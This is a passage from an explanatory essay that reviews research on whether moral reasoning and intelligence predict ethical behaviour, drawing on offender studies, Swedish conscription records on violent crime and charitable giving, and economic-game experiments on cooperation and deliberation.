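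The offender studies also don't establish which came first, the poor reasoning or the offending. Stams and colleagues found larger gaps for offenders in custody, and the gap also varied with how long they had been there. Young people who reason poorly may commit the offences that lead to long sentences, but detention may also hold back their reasoning, since inmates spend their days among other offenders, under rules that somebody else enforces. The gap was also larger when the scorers knew which interviews came from offenders, so the scorers' expectations probably inflated some of the results.

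Wu and Liu found that moral reasoning had a weaker link with unethical behaviour in adults than in children and adolescents, so findings about young offenders may not apply to adults. Perhaps most adults already understand why theft and fraud are wrong, and those who commit them differ from other people mainly in what they want or what they can get away with.

Other psychologists have tried to explain the judgment–action gap through moral identity, which is how central being moral is to a person's sense of self. Someone who would feel like a fraud after cheating has a motive to be honest that a skilled reasoner may lack. But Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?*, found a correlation of only 0.22 between moral identity and moral behaviour across 111 studies, no stronger than the correlation for moral reasoning. The true figure is probably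 lower, since the correlation was stronger in studies that relied entirely on self-reports.

The two measures together might still predict conduct better than either alone. If moral reasoning and moral identity were uncorrelated, a prediction based on both would correlate with conduct at about 0.33. They probably overlap somewhat, which would lower that figure, but observing more than one or two acts per person would raise it.

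### Whether the scores measure intelligence or politics

A moral interview also tests how well someone can explain a complicated idea, so intelligence could account for the link between interview scores and conduct.

A rough calculation suggests that intelligence would explain only part of the link between moral reasoning and good conduct. Suppose that moral reasoning correlates at 0.24 with good conduct and at 0.4 with intelligence, and that intelligence correlates at 0.2 with good conduct. Among people of equal intelligence, moral reasoning would still correlate at about 0.18 with good conduct. For intelligence to explain the whole link, it would have to correlate at 0.6 with good conduct, which is far stronger than most correlations of this kind.

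Stams and colleagues also found that young offenders reasoned at lower stages than non-offenders, even after controlling for intelligence, age, gender and social background. The gap was large for offenders with low intelligence and moderate for those with average intelligence. It was also larger on tests where people had to produce their own reasons than on tests where they had to recognize them. Verbal skill may explain this difference, or recognition tests may overstate the reasoning ability of people who could not have thought of the reasons themselves.

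A person can also be bright without reasoning at a high stage. Tommy had an IQ of 120, higher than about 90 per cent of people, but had reached only stage 3 at 16. Kohlberg called him a slow developer in moral judgment. Intelligence may be necessary but not sufficient for reaching the higher stages. A person has to be able to follow an argument about rights and contracts before using one.

The political objection is that Kohlberg built his own outlook into the stages. He named stage 4 "law and order" and placed it below two stages at which people judge the law by its effects on rights and welfare. A thoughtful conservative might argue that inherited institutions deserve deference because they contain more wisdom than any one person's principles. A scorer could easily notice only the deference and score the argument at stage 4. Kohlberg was open about his sympathies. He used Martin Luther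 King as an example of principled reasoning, and according to the psychologist Daniel Noon, he agreed with King that morality should rest on a philosophical ideal instead of adjustment to society, a definition under which Black protesters could be moral exemplars.

Family background is a serious problem for the Berkeley study. Haan found that active protesters tended to come from liberal families. Students from such families were more likely to support the sit-in, and if they had also learned the language of individual rights at home, they would have scored higher in the interview. Stage and protest would then be correlated even if moral reasoning had no effect on anyone's decision.

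The political objection applies mainly to claims about the top two stages, for which the studies of conduct have always had the fewest people. It is a much smaller problem for the rest of the evidence. Liberals and conservatives both disapprove of cheating on tests and of keeping payment for a questionnaire they never return. Political outlook is also unlikely to explain the gap between young offenders and their classmates, especially as many of the offenders reason below stage 4, where the political dispute begins.

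### People who understand but may not care

People high in psychopathy tend to lack empathy and guilt, lie, and act on impulse. They also commit more crimes than others. If bad conduct came mostly from poor moral reasoning, we would expect them to reason very badly.

Marshall and colleagues pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants and found that psychopathic people reason about morality only slightly worse than others, if at all. On Kohlberg-style tests, psychopathy had a correlation of 0.10 with poorer moral reasoning, which could have been chance. The link was clearer in the five samples that used the P score, where psychopathy had a correlation of −0.22 with the score. The meta-analysis also included studies of dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. Its unpublished studies averaged close to zero and its published ones 0.18, so the overall results may slightly overstate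 the link. In one study from 1977, psychopathic people scored higher than others on Kohlberg's interview.

The sacrifice dilemmas also showed a small link, of 0.16, but that is hard to call a failure of reasoning. The researchers counted willingness to kill one person to save five as atypical. Many philosophers have defended that choice, and someone could also make it because killing does not upset them.

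Some researchers conclude that psychopathic people know right from wrong but do not care enough to act on it. A smaller set of studies gives this some support. These studies asked people which considerations mattered to their moral judgments, and those high in psychopathy gave less weight to whether somebody was harmed (a correlation of −0.26). They also gave less weight to fairness, purity and authority, and the correlation for harm was not reliably stronger than the others. The results therefore fit a general lack of interest in morality about as well as a specific indifference to suffering.

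Marshall and colleagues mention other explanations. Psychopathy combines several traits, so an overall score could hide a problem that is linked to only one of them. The tests also use hypothetical stories. A person may reason normally about Heinz because nothing is at stake, but reason badly when they could gain money by harming someone.

Stams and colleagues found one of their largest gaps in moral reasoning among young offenders with psychopathic disorder, which also complicates the idea that psychopathic people have normal moral understanding. Those offenders had been diagnosed and had broken the law, while many participants in the psychopathy studies were students or members of the public who had filled in a personality questionnaire. A student who scored high for callousness may have grown up with every chance to learn how to discuss ethics. Some young offenders may have trouble both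 understanding morality and caring about it, and better moral reasoning would at most help with the understanding.

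## Swedish conscripts: intelligence scores, violent crime and giving

Until 2007, every young man in Sweden had to report for military enlistment at about 18, and staying away was a punishable offence. At enlistment he took an intelligence test. Researchers can use Swedes' personal identity numbers to link a man's score to records of what he did decades later, including criminal convictions, gifts to charity and voting.

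These records avoid some weaknesses of the studies of young offenders. Most of the conscripts' violent offences came after the test, so time in custody usually cannot explain a low score. The records also cover nearly all men. In the 1990s, fewer than 5 per cent did not enlist, usually because of illness or intellectual disability. The main gap is women, who could volunteer but rarely did.

The test had four parts, covering logical, verbal, spatial and technical ability. High scorers got more attractive positions during their service, so most men had a reason to try. The military converted the results to a nine-point scale with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A score of 1 corresponds to an IQ below 76, 5 to an IQ of about 100, and 9 to an IQ above 126.

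### Violent convictions along the nine-point scale

In *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) studied 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975 and identified those convicted of at least one violent crime between 1973 and 2009. They counted homicide, assault, robbery, arson and several kinds of threat as violent crimes, but excluded sexual offences, which may have different causes. Swedish law does not allow plea bargaining, so defendants could not trade a violent charge for a milder one.

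Among men with a full brother in the study, those with a violent conviction had an average score of 3.9, compared with 5.2 for the rest, a gap of about 10 IQ points. *Violent Crime* (Frisell, 2012), a doctoral thesis that includes this research, reports that 20 per cent of men with the lowest score had a violent conviction, compared with 1 per cent of men with the highest.

The researchers summarized the link as a probit coefficient of −0.19. A probit model assumes that men's propensities to violent crime form a bell curve and that a man is convicted if his propensity is above a certain threshold. A coefficient of −0.19 means that each extra point on the nine-point scale corresponds to an expected propensity 0.19 standard deviations lower. The lowest and highest scores are eight points apart, so the model predicts a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations between them. That corresponds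 to a drop in the conviction rate from 20 per cent to 1 per cent.

On this estimate, about 5.4 per cent of men with an average score have a violent conviction, compared with about 2.3 per cent of men who score one standard deviation (two points) higher. This difference is much larger than one would expect from most of the correlations between moral reasoning and conduct. But the score is still a poor guide to whether an individual man has a violent conviction, since four in five men with the lowest score have none.

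### Comparing brothers

Boys who score well may also have had calmer homes, so Frisell and colleagues first adjusted for family income, the size of the town, and whether the boy lived with a single mother. The coefficient changed only from −0.19 to −0.18.

Census data cannot show that family background hardly matters, because a census records very little of it. Two households with the same income in the same town can differ in whether the parents read to their children or hit them. To account for such differences, researchers can use a within-family comparison, checking whether the higher-scoring of two brothers is less likely to have a conviction. Anything that affected both brothers equally cannot explain a difference between them, even if nobody measured it.

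Frisell and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that had compared siblings in this way. One, from 1936, compared 105 delinquents with their siblings, and the other used 411 London twins aged 13. Neither found a statistically significant link between intelligence and misconduct within families, but both were too small to rule one out. The Swedish registers supplied 119,195 pairs of full brothers.

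The coefficient between full brothers was −0.10. The table shows the approximate risk of a violent conviction implied by each coefficient, assuming a 5.4 per cent risk for a man with an average score.

| Score | Approximate IQ | Risk, from comparing all men (−0.19) | Risk, from comparing full brothers (−0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 76 | 20% | 11% |
| 3 | 85 | 11% | 8% |
| 5 | 100 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
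| 7 | 115 | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| 9 | Above 126 | 0.9% | 2.2% |

Taken at face value, this means that the brothers' shared background accounts for nearly half of the link, which is probably an overestimate because comparing brothers also magnifies the effect of errors in the test.

Suppose that 20 per cent of the variation in scores is luck, such as a bad night's sleep. Full brothers' scores correlate at 0.49, so roughly 49 per cent of the variation is common to both brothers and 51 per cent is not. Brothers don't share this luck, so all of it falls within the 51 per cent. Luck therefore makes up a fifth of the differences between men in general but almost two fifths of the differences between brothers. If the higher-scoring brother was often just luckier, scores will predict conduct less well among brothers, even if intelligence matters as much as it seemed to among men in general.

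Frisell and colleagues calculated how far the coefficient should fall for this reason alone. They could not find published figures on this test's reliability (how consistent its scores were). When men retook an older version after one to four years, their two scores correlated at 0.80 to 0.89, so the researchers assumed a reliability of 0.8 to 0.9. They also compared half-brothers, whose scores are less alike.

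| Pairs | Correlation between their scores | Coefficient, ignoring pairs | Coefficient within pairs | Expected within pairs from test error alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full brothers | 0.49 | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.14 to −0.17 |
| Half-brothers raised together | 0.33 | −0.18 | −0.13 | −0.16 to −0.17 |
| Half-brothers raised apart | 0.24 | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.16 to −0.17 |

Test error can fully explain the small drop among half-brothers raised apart, but it can explain the drops among brothers who grew up together only if the test was much less reliable than such tests usually are. So something in the shared home seems to make boys both score lower and become more violent. Frisell and colleagues suggest it could be parenting, including abuse or neglect, but had no data to test this.

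When full brothers are compared, the observed coefficient is about 60 to 70 per cent of what it would be if test error were the only thing reducing it. Shared background therefore probably explains 30 to 40 per cent of the link. Intelligence may explain the rest, but something else could too.

### Causes that brothers do not share

Brothers who score differently must differ for some reason, and that reason may also affect their conduct. Suppose one of two brothers suffers a head injury at 12, which lowers his test score and makes him impulsive. Injuries like this may account for very little of the variation in scores across Sweden, but they account for a larger share of the variation between brothers, who have many of the other causes in common. Frisell's thesis shows mathematically that comparing siblings can increase the bias from such causes. The comparison reduces bias only from causes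 in which siblings are more alike than they are in the trait under study.

Genes are a more common source of differences between full brothers, who share only about half of the genetic variation found between people. One brother may therefore inherit both a lower score and a quicker temper. Impulsivity is about as heritable as intelligence, and Frisell and colleagues accept that their method cannot separate the two. In other research, sons of men convicted of violent crime scored about half a standard deviation lower at conscription than sons of men with no conviction. The gap shrank as researchers accounted for more of the genes that fathers and sons share, and eventually disappeared. Some of the same genes therefore seem to be involved in both low scores and crime.

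Researchers can now study genes more directly with a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of many genetic variants. *Genetics and Crime* reports on two groups of people followed from birth. In both, people with fewer of the variants associated with longer schooling were more likely to have a criminal record. A score one standard deviation lower was associated with a 20 to 30 per cent greater risk of a caution or conviction. Most people with very low scores still had no record.

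This finding helps with the problem that bad conduct could lower a boy's measured intelligence, since a boy who is already in trouble may skip school or not bother with a test. Bad conduct can't change the genes he was born with. But years of schooling depend on patience and obedience as well as intelligence, so the variants may affect crime through any of these. Parents who pass on the variants also tend to provide a different kind of home. Comparing siblings does not fully solve this. In *Interpreting polygenic score effects in sibling analysis*, Fletcher, Wu and colleagues (2024) used family data and simulations to show that the method generally fails to isolate the direct effect of a person's own genes.

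Mental illness may also help explain the link between low scores and crime. Hutten and colleagues pooled 101 studies, published from 2000 to early 2025, that gave mental tests to 12,789 offenders and non-offenders. On average, offenders scored 0.44 of a standard deviation lower. The gap was widest for language (0.53) and for social cognition (0.56), which includes skills such as reading other people's emotions. But the gap largely disappeared when offenders were compared with non-offending patients from clinics. Offenders may therefore score poorly partly because many of them have the same disorders as those patients. Their difficulties could still contribute to crime, but poor reasoning of this kind is also common among people who do not offend.

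Intelligence also seems to matter more for people at high risk of offending than for those at low risk. Researchers pooled long-term studies and compared the two groups. Among high-risk people, the odds of staying out of trouble were about 2.3 times as high for those with higher intelligence. Among low-risk people, they were about 1.3 times as high, and that smaller effect could have been chance. Perhaps school offers a clever boy in a rough neighbourhood a way out, while a boy whose friends and relatives all obey the law has little need of one. In that case, intelligence reduces crime largely by giving people better alternatives rather than a better understanding of right and wrong.

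### Clever offenders and the risk of getting caught

Conviction records also miss most crime. Frisell cites Swedish surveys from 2006 and 2007 in which victims reported 34 per cent of assaults to the police. About 20 per cent of reported violent crimes led to a prosecution. If that rate applies to assaults, about 7 in every 100 assaults led to one.

Low-scoring men may be overrepresented among those seven because of what criminologists call differential detection. Frisell and colleagues thought such men were probably easier to identify, less deceptive under questioning, and worse at defending themselves in court.

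Cleverer offenders would have to be much better at avoiding conviction to explain the whole link. Suppose men with an average score and men one standard deviation above it were equally violent. For the share with convictions to fall from 5.4 to 2.3 per cent, the cleverer offenders would have to avoid ever being convicted in more than half of the cases in which average offenders would be convicted. Repeat offending makes this even harder. A man who commits 20 assaults, with a 7 per cent chance of prosecution each time, has a 77 per cent chance of ending up in court at least once. A man clever enough to halve the risk each time still has a 51 per cent chance.

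Researchers can measure offending without court records by asking people what they have done. Frisell notes that the link between intelligence and convictions is about as strong as the one earlier studies found between intelligence and self-reported antisocial behaviour. This is fairly good evidence that low-scoring men do commit more violence, although clever offenders may also be more careful about what they admit on a questionnaire.

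The criminologist James Oleson found the opposite in a survey of 465 people with very high IQs, averaging about 149, and 756 controls. The high-IQ group reported more offending than the controls but fewer convictions.

The survey is weak evidence that very intelligent people commit more crime. Oleson found many of the high-IQ respondents through a society that admits only people with exceptional scores, and clever people who are content with their work and friends may see little reason to join one. People who have broken the law may also be keener than others to fill in a questionnaire about crime. Some may have exaggerated, and others may have remembered more. The controls had an average IQ of about 115, so the survey mostly compares bright people with extremely bright people and provides little evidence about the range of scores in which the Swedish risks change most.

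The study is more useful as evidence about detection. Each respondent reported both offences and convictions, so even a sample with too many offenders could show how often offending leads to a conviction. The high-IQ group was apparently convicted less often for its offences. Its members may have been better at avoiding suspicion, had better lawyers or looked more respectable. They may also have committed more of the offences that the police rarely pursue.

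The Swedish study did not cover white-collar crime. Assault doesn't require a particular job, but embezzling from a pension fund usually requires one that involves handling other people's money, and more intelligent people are more likely to get such jobs. Fraud is also easier to hide from its victim than assault. A customer who pays the same invoice twice may never notice, and if he does, the bookkeeper can call it a mistake. Intelligence could therefore reduce violence while increasing both the opportunity to commit fraud and the chance of getting away with it, so data on violent convictions alone cannot establish whether more intelligent people do less harm overall.

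### Giving, voting and cars

People can avoid crime without doing anything for others. *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2025) used the enlistment scores of 1.2 million people, nearly all men, to study three acts that benefit others at some personal sacrifice: giving to charity, voting, and owning a car that ran on electricity, ethanol, natural gas or biodiesel.

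Uppsala University's *Intelligence linked to behaviors that benefit society* reports that men who scored one standard deviation higher were 40 per cent more likely to give, 31 per cent more likely to vote and 14 per cent more likely to own such a car.

Elinder and Erixson reported almost the same figures in an earlier working paper, which also describes the twin comparison in detail. The table shows how much more likely a man was to do each act if he scored one standard deviation higher.

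| Act | All men, published article | All men, working paper | Between twin brothers, working paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving to charity | 40% | 41% | 26% |
| Voting | 31% | 30% | 11% |
| Owning an eco-friendly car | 14% | 14% | 13% |

The percentages are relative to how common each act was. About 17 in every 100 men gave to charity, compared with about 24 among men whose intelligence scores were one standard deviation above average, or about 22 based on the twin comparison. About 43 in every 100 men voted, compared with about 56 among those one standard deviation above average, or about 48 based on the twin comparison.

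When Elinder and Erixson compared twins, the link between intelligence and voting shrank by almost two thirds, while the link between intelligence and giving shrank by only about a third. Perhaps families pass on the habit of voting more than the habit of giving. The result for car ownership was the weakest. Petrova (2026) reports in *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving* that the published analysis used 5,786 pairs of twins, compared with 5,890 in the working paper, and that the difference in car ownership between twins was no longer statistically significant.

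Elinder and Erixson counted two men as twins if they had the same parents and were born in the same quarter of the same year. This definition includes fraternal twins, who are no more alike genetically than other brothers, so comparing twins removes only some of the influence of genes.

Measurement error also affects the twin comparison. With a test reliability of about 0.85, it would typically put two equally able men about one point apart. The twins had the same score in 30 per cent of pairs, and many of the others were probably only a point apart. Elinder and Erixson report that correcting for unreliability hardly changed their results. That is surprising, given how much error Frisell and colleagues expected when comparing ordinary brothers, and the true differences between twins may be somewhat larger than the table shows.

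The working paper also covers about 3,000 women who volunteered for enlistment. Women who scored one standard deviation higher were 22 per cent more likely to give and 16 per cent more likely to vote, with no clear difference in car ownership. The pattern is therefore not confined to men, though women who volunteer for the army are an unusual group.

### Whether these acts measure ethics

Elinder and Erixson mention several reasons why intelligent people might give more. Singer argues that reasoning leads people to take strangers' interests into account. Other writers suggest that intelligent people can more easily earn back what they give away, that generosity advertises their success, or that they are better at seeing how a favour will be returned. Tax records would look the same under each explanation, but only Singer's implies that intelligence makes people more ethical.

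Income might explain the link between intelligence and giving, since even between identical twins, the one with the higher IQ tends to earn more. Elinder and Erixson therefore compared twins again after adjusting for income, education, marriage and children. In the working paper, the estimates hardly changed. In the published version, education explained part of the link but income did not. Erixson told Uppsala University he was surprised that higher earnings did not explain why intelligent people were more generous.

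These adjustments make it unlikely that current income explains much of the link, but they do not rule out other financial explanations. The researchers averaged each man's income over the years in which they measured his conduct, except for voting, where they used a single year. Two men with the same measured income could still differ in how secure their future earnings were, how much they had saved, or whether they expected to inherit a house.

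Education is harder to adjust for, because it is partly a result of intelligence. Suppose twin brothers both finish a law degree, but one scored two points lower at 18. The lower-scoring twin probably needed unusual determination to finish. If determined people also give more, comparing him with his brother will make intelligence look less important than it is. Frisell and colleagues raise the same problem about studies of crime that adjust for school performance. Adjusting for years of education can also leave intelligence looking more important than it is, because the number of years doesn't show what people studied or whom they met. For example, a man whose colleagues all sponsor a child abroad may do so mainly to fit in.

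Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle (2015), in *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class on Prosocial Behavior*, found that people of higher social class were more helpful in many ways. In large samples from several countries, they were usually more likely to give to charity and to volunteer. They also gave a larger percentage of their family income, so their higher incomes alone don't explain their larger donations. But people of higher class tend to have more education and better jobs, and so probably higher test scores. Their intelligence could explain their generosity, or their class could explain why intelligent people appear more generous.

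During the years of the study, Swedish donors only had to give the charity a personal identity number, and the charity reported the gift. If donors had needed to claim the tax relief themselves, the register of gifts might have mostly shown who understood the forms. The tax reduction applied to people who gave at least 2,000 kronor (about $200) in a year. If they had been giving mainly for the reduction, many would have given just that amount, but the working paper found no such cluster. Many people gave 2,400 kronor, probably as 200 kronor a month.

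The register left out gifts below 200 kronor, anonymous gifts such as coins in a collection box, and help that people gave directly to someone they knew. Recorded gifts made up 47 per cent of the money the approved charities received. If less educated people prefer to give in cash, the register will make them look less generous than they are.

Voting depends even more on information. The election studied was the 2009 European Parliament election, in which turnout was only 45.5 per cent. Many people who stayed at home may not have known what the parliament did, and some may have thought, almost always correctly, that their vote would make no difference. Those who voted may have done so out of civic duty or to support whichever party promised them the most.

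Car ownership is the least convincing of the three measures. Elinder and Erixson counted a household as having an eco-friendly car if anyone in it had owned one between 2007 and 2015. Everyone else counted as not having one, including people who had no car and cycled to work. Cleaner cars usually cost more than similar conventional ones, so buying one involves a sacrifice, but buyers may also like new technology or want to impress their neighbours.

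To check whether good character in general explained the results, the researchers used psychologists' ratings of each man's emotional stability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility, made at enlistment. These ratings correlated at 0.38 with intelligence. But between twins with the same intelligence score, the one with the higher rating was no more likely to give, vote or own a cleaner car. This suggests that the link with intelligence did not simply reflect reliability or self-discipline. However, the psychologists were looking for good soldiers, so their ratings may not show how kind the men were.

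In a survey, 581 of the men rated their own altruism. Those who scored one standard deviation higher in intelligence rated themselves 0.15 of a standard deviation more altruistic. Under the survey's terms, Elinder and Erixson could not check these ratings against the registers, so nobody knows whether the men who called themselves altruistic gave more.

Blood donation avoids some of these difficulties, because giving blood takes time and causes discomfort but requires hardly any money. *Learning to give* used polygenic scores and comparisons of siblings in the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study, a long-running American survey. People with more of the genetic variants associated with longer schooling were more likely to have given blood, as well as money. Family environment also contributed to the link between education and helping others. The result makes a purely financial explanation less likely,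 but blood donation is another organized activity, and educated people may be more used to dealing with organizations.

Elinder and Erixson accept that less intelligent people may be just as helpful, or more so, in ways that registers don't record. For example, their study would record none of the three behaviours it measured for a man who drives his elderly neighbour to the shops in an old petrol car, gives cash to people who ask and forgets to vote in the European election.

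## Economic games and lying tasks

Economists and psychologists can avoid some of the problems with registers by exposing all volunteers to the same temptation, with real money at stake, and recording each decision.

These experiments address two questions. One is whether people who score higher on mental tests give more, cooperate more or lie less. The other is whether the same people would behave differently if an experimenter made them stop and think. The two are easy to confuse, but reasoning ability is different from deliberation. Someone who reasons well may be generous without deliberating, and a minute of deliberation does not make a poor reasoner better at reasoning.

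### Three games

In the dictator game, one player receives some money, say $10, and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has to accept the decision. *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) compares this to donating to charity. If the players are anonymous and never meet again, the first player cannot profit from giving.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, they earn 48 points each if both cooperate and 25 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the cooperator 12. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet two defectors earn about half as much as two cooperators. Thielmann and colleagues give two countries building up their armies as an example of this dilemma.

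The public goods game extends this problem to a group. Suppose four players hold 20 units each and can put any number of them into a common pot. Every unit in the pot returns 0.4 units to each player, including those who contributed nothing. The table shows what one player ends up with.

| What the other three do | The player contributes all 20 | The player keeps all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| All contribute 20 | 32 | 44 |
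| None contributes | 8 | 20 |

Each unit contributed produces 1.6 units for the group but returns only 0.4 to the contributor, who therefore loses 0.6. Whatever the others do, a player ends up 12 units better off by keeping everything than by contributing everything. If all four players keep everything, they finish with 20 units each, when they could have had 32 by contributing everything.

People behave fairly consistently in these games. Thielmann and colleagues cite research in which people's choices correlated at about 0.7 to 0.8 when they played the same game on two occasions, and at about 0.4 when they played different games. Someone's generosity in one game is therefore a reasonable guide to their generosity in another, at least in a laboratory.

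### Whether abler people give more to strangers

A selfish player who understood the rules would give nothing in a dictator game and contribute nothing in a public goods game. If reasoning ability mainly helps people pursue their own interests, better reasoners should give less. If Singer is right that reasoning leads people to take strangers' interests into account, better reasoners should give more.

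Han, Shi and colleagues (2012), in *Intelligence and Prosocial Behavior*, found no clear difference in contributions between primary school pupils in Beijing with higher and lower IQs. They gave each child ten tokens and described a magic table that multiplied whatever the children put on it by five, then shared it among six players. Children with IQs of 120 or more contributed 7.75 tokens on average, compared with 6.65 for those with IQs of 100 or less. The top group had only 12 children, so the true difference could be anywhere from their contributing about one token less to three tokens more.

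Their dictator game is better evidence, because it compared 80 high scorers with 120 average and 40 low scorers. High scorers gave 5.25, average scorers 5.00 and low scorers 4.90, which suggests that any difference is small.

The researchers did find a difference when children had to state the smallest offer they would accept from another player. If the offer was lower, both players got nothing. The high scorers demanded 3.15 on average and the low scorers 4.80. Han and colleagues treat a low demand as prosocial, but it is also sensible for a selfish player, who gains nothing by turning down a small offer.

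Other researchers have found that more intelligent people are more generous. Kobe Millet and Siegfried Dewitte sorted players of a repeated public goods game into altruists, cooperators and egoists by how much they contributed. The altruists did better than the other two groups on Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete visual patterns. But egoists scored about as well as cooperators, so generosity did not rise steadily with intelligence. Millet and Dewitte suggested that the altruists were advertising their intelligence.

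Results from a trust game are harder to explain by self-interest. The first player can send money to the second, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player can return some or keep it all. Stephen Burks and colleagues found in 2009 that people with higher IQs sent more. As second players, they also returned more to partners who had sent a lot and less to partners who had sent little. Returning money is the last move and brings no material gain, so these players were not simply better at maximizing their earnings. They were rewarding generosity and punishing meanness, which is a narrower virtue than helping anyone in need.

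People with greater reasoning ability seem to be about as generous as others in one-off games, or somewhat more generous. The pattern is weaker than in the Swedish charity records, but the Swedish study had a million participants and could detect much smaller differences.

### Why abler groups cooperate more in repeated games

The results are clearer when people play the prisoner's dilemma with the same partner many times. In 2008, the economist Garett Jones compared such experiments at American universities. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, a college entrance test. But selective universities also differ from others in wealth and in how well students know one another, so intelligence may not be the reason.

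Nancy Segal and Scott Hershberger had twins play 100 rounds of an economic game against each other. Pairs with a higher average IQ cooperated more often (a correlation of 0.31). But twins have unusual reasons to treat each other well, including that they will see each other again after the game.

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) ran a better test in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*. They gave students at a British university Raven's matrices, then invited the higher and lower scorers back to separate sessions without explaining how they had formed the groups. The students played a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given above. After each round there was a 75 per cent chance of another round with the same partner. When a match ended, they started another with a new partner.

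Higher and lower scorers cooperated at similar rates at first. By the end, the higher scorers were cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time and the lower scorers about 40 per cent.

Foresight alone could produce this result. Suppose a player cares only about points and expects the partner to cooperate until somebody defects, and to defect from then on. A match lasts four rounds on average, so cooperating throughout earns 48 points a round, or about 192 in total. Defecting immediately earns 50 in the first round and 25 in each later round, or about 125 in total. A player who can work this out has a selfish reason to cooperate, much like people at Kohlberg's stage 2, who do favours to get favours back.

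To test whether the higher scorers simply liked cooperating, Proto and colleagues lowered the chance of another round to 50 per cent, so that matches lasted two rounds on average. Cooperation could still earn players more, but they had less to gain from it and just as much to lose from trusting a defector. A selfish player should therefore cooperate only if there is at least a 38 per cent chance that the partner will too, compared with 16 per cent in the longer matches. Apart from one unusual session, higher and lower scorers cooperated at similarly low rates.

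The students' stated motives are consistent with this. The two groups were about equally likely to say they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice.

Proto and colleagues think much of the difference came from mistakes in carrying out a strategy. They compare these mistakes to "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule but fail to follow it. In one test of goal neglect, people see pairs of letters and numbers and read out only the letters on the right. When an occasional minus sign appears, they are supposed to switch to the left. People with lower intelligence scores more often keep reading from the right, even though they can explain what the sign means. Similarly, a player may know that cooperation earns more in the long run and still take the extra 2 points. Better mental control could narrow this gap between judgment and action without changing what the person values.

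In line with this explanation, the two groups behaved much more alike in games where breaking an agreement brought no immediate gain. Lower scorers also seemed to benefit from playing with higher scorers. In mixed sessions, both groups cooperated more over time and their earnings converged, so the higher scorers do not seem to have exploited the lower scorers.

The effect of intelligence on cooperation may depend on whether players know each other's intelligence. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell when players were told this information. More intelligent players were less trusting of less intelligent partners.

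### Whether thinking it over makes people more selfish

Researchers study the effect of deliberation by randomly assigning people to conditions that make careful thought easier or harder. They may impose a short deadline, have people remember a seven-digit number while they decide, tire them out with a demanding task first, or ask them to follow their intuition. Random assignment should balance differences in intelligence or upbringing across the conditions.

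The psychologist David Rand expected deliberation to make people less cooperative in one-off games. In everyday life, people usually meet again and have reputations to protect, so cooperation tends to benefit them and becomes a habit. Rand proposed that people bring this habit into the laboratory, where they realize, if they think a little, that nobody can retaliate. He called cooperation "pure" when it could not benefit the player and "strategic" when it could. He expected deliberation to reduce only pure cooperation, because a thoughtful player still has a reason to cooperate in strategic settings.

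*Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (Rand, 2016) pooled 67 studies with 17,647 participants. As the theory predicted, there was 17.3 per cent more pure cooperation when experimenters promoted intuition, a difference of about 6 percentage points, but no significant difference in strategic cooperation. If this is right, reflection makes people treat strangers they will never meet again somewhat worse.

Later work has greatly weakened this conclusion. In 2017, a group of laboratories led by Samantha Bouwmeester repeated one of Rand's best-known experiments, in which people had to either decide quickly or wait first. The laboratories registered their plans in advance and found that the deadline had no effect on cooperation when they included all participants.

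Many people miss the deadline, so the result can depend on whether they are included in the analysis. If confused participants read slowly and tend to give at random, dropping everyone who answers late removes confused people from the hurried group but leaves them in the other group. The two groups then differ in more than how long they had to think. Rand's main estimate excluded people who had not followed the instructions, and including them reduced the effect to about 4 percentage points.

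When other researchers updated the analysis with 36 more experiments and included every participant, they found an effect of only 2.2 percentage points. Most of that came from six experiments in which telling people to rely on emotion instead of reason increased cooperation by about 15 points. Without those six, the effect was 1 point and could have been zero. Telling people to rely on emotion may also hint that the experimenter hopes they will be generous, so those six experiments are a poor test of what people do when they have less time to think. If the true effect is 1 percentage point, an experiment would need about 50,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting it.

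Experiments on giving have found even less of an effect. *Altruism, fast and slow* (Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens, 2020) pooled 60 experiments, which had 12,574 participants in total. Most were dictator games, and the rest involved decisions about donating to charity. Promoting intuition made people more selfish in 57 per cent of the experiments and more generous in 43 per cent. Only 13 results were statistically significant, eight showing more selfishness and five more generosity. The average effect was −0.015 of a standard deviation, and the true average is probably no larger than 0.07 in either direction.

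An average near zero could hide opposite effects in different people. Deliberation might, for example, make kind people less generous and selfish people more so. Fromell and colleagues tested whether gender, stakes or type of participant explained the mixed results, but found that they explained little. They also reasoned that if people's first impulse conflicted with their considered view, in either direction, choosing between their own money and somebody else's should tire them. They found no sign of this in a new experiment.

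These studies are good evidence that a few extra seconds of thought do not make most people noticeably more or less generous. They are much weaker evidence about the kind of reflection Singer had in mind, in which a person hears objections to a principle and revises it over months or years. Most participants also had little new to discover by thinking, since the rules of a dictator game are immediately obvious.

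Capraro (2024), in *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality*, suggests that people's intuitions in these experiments are mainly about self-preservation. People intuitively avoid harm to themselves, dislike getting less than others, and avoid harming others, especially when doing so is risky. Capraro also notes that a few studies of brain stimulation and brain damage give more mixed results on cooperation. Some of them suggest that activity in a frontal brain area involved in self-control makes people more cooperative, the opposite of what Rand's theory predicts.

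### Detecting lies from a group's reports

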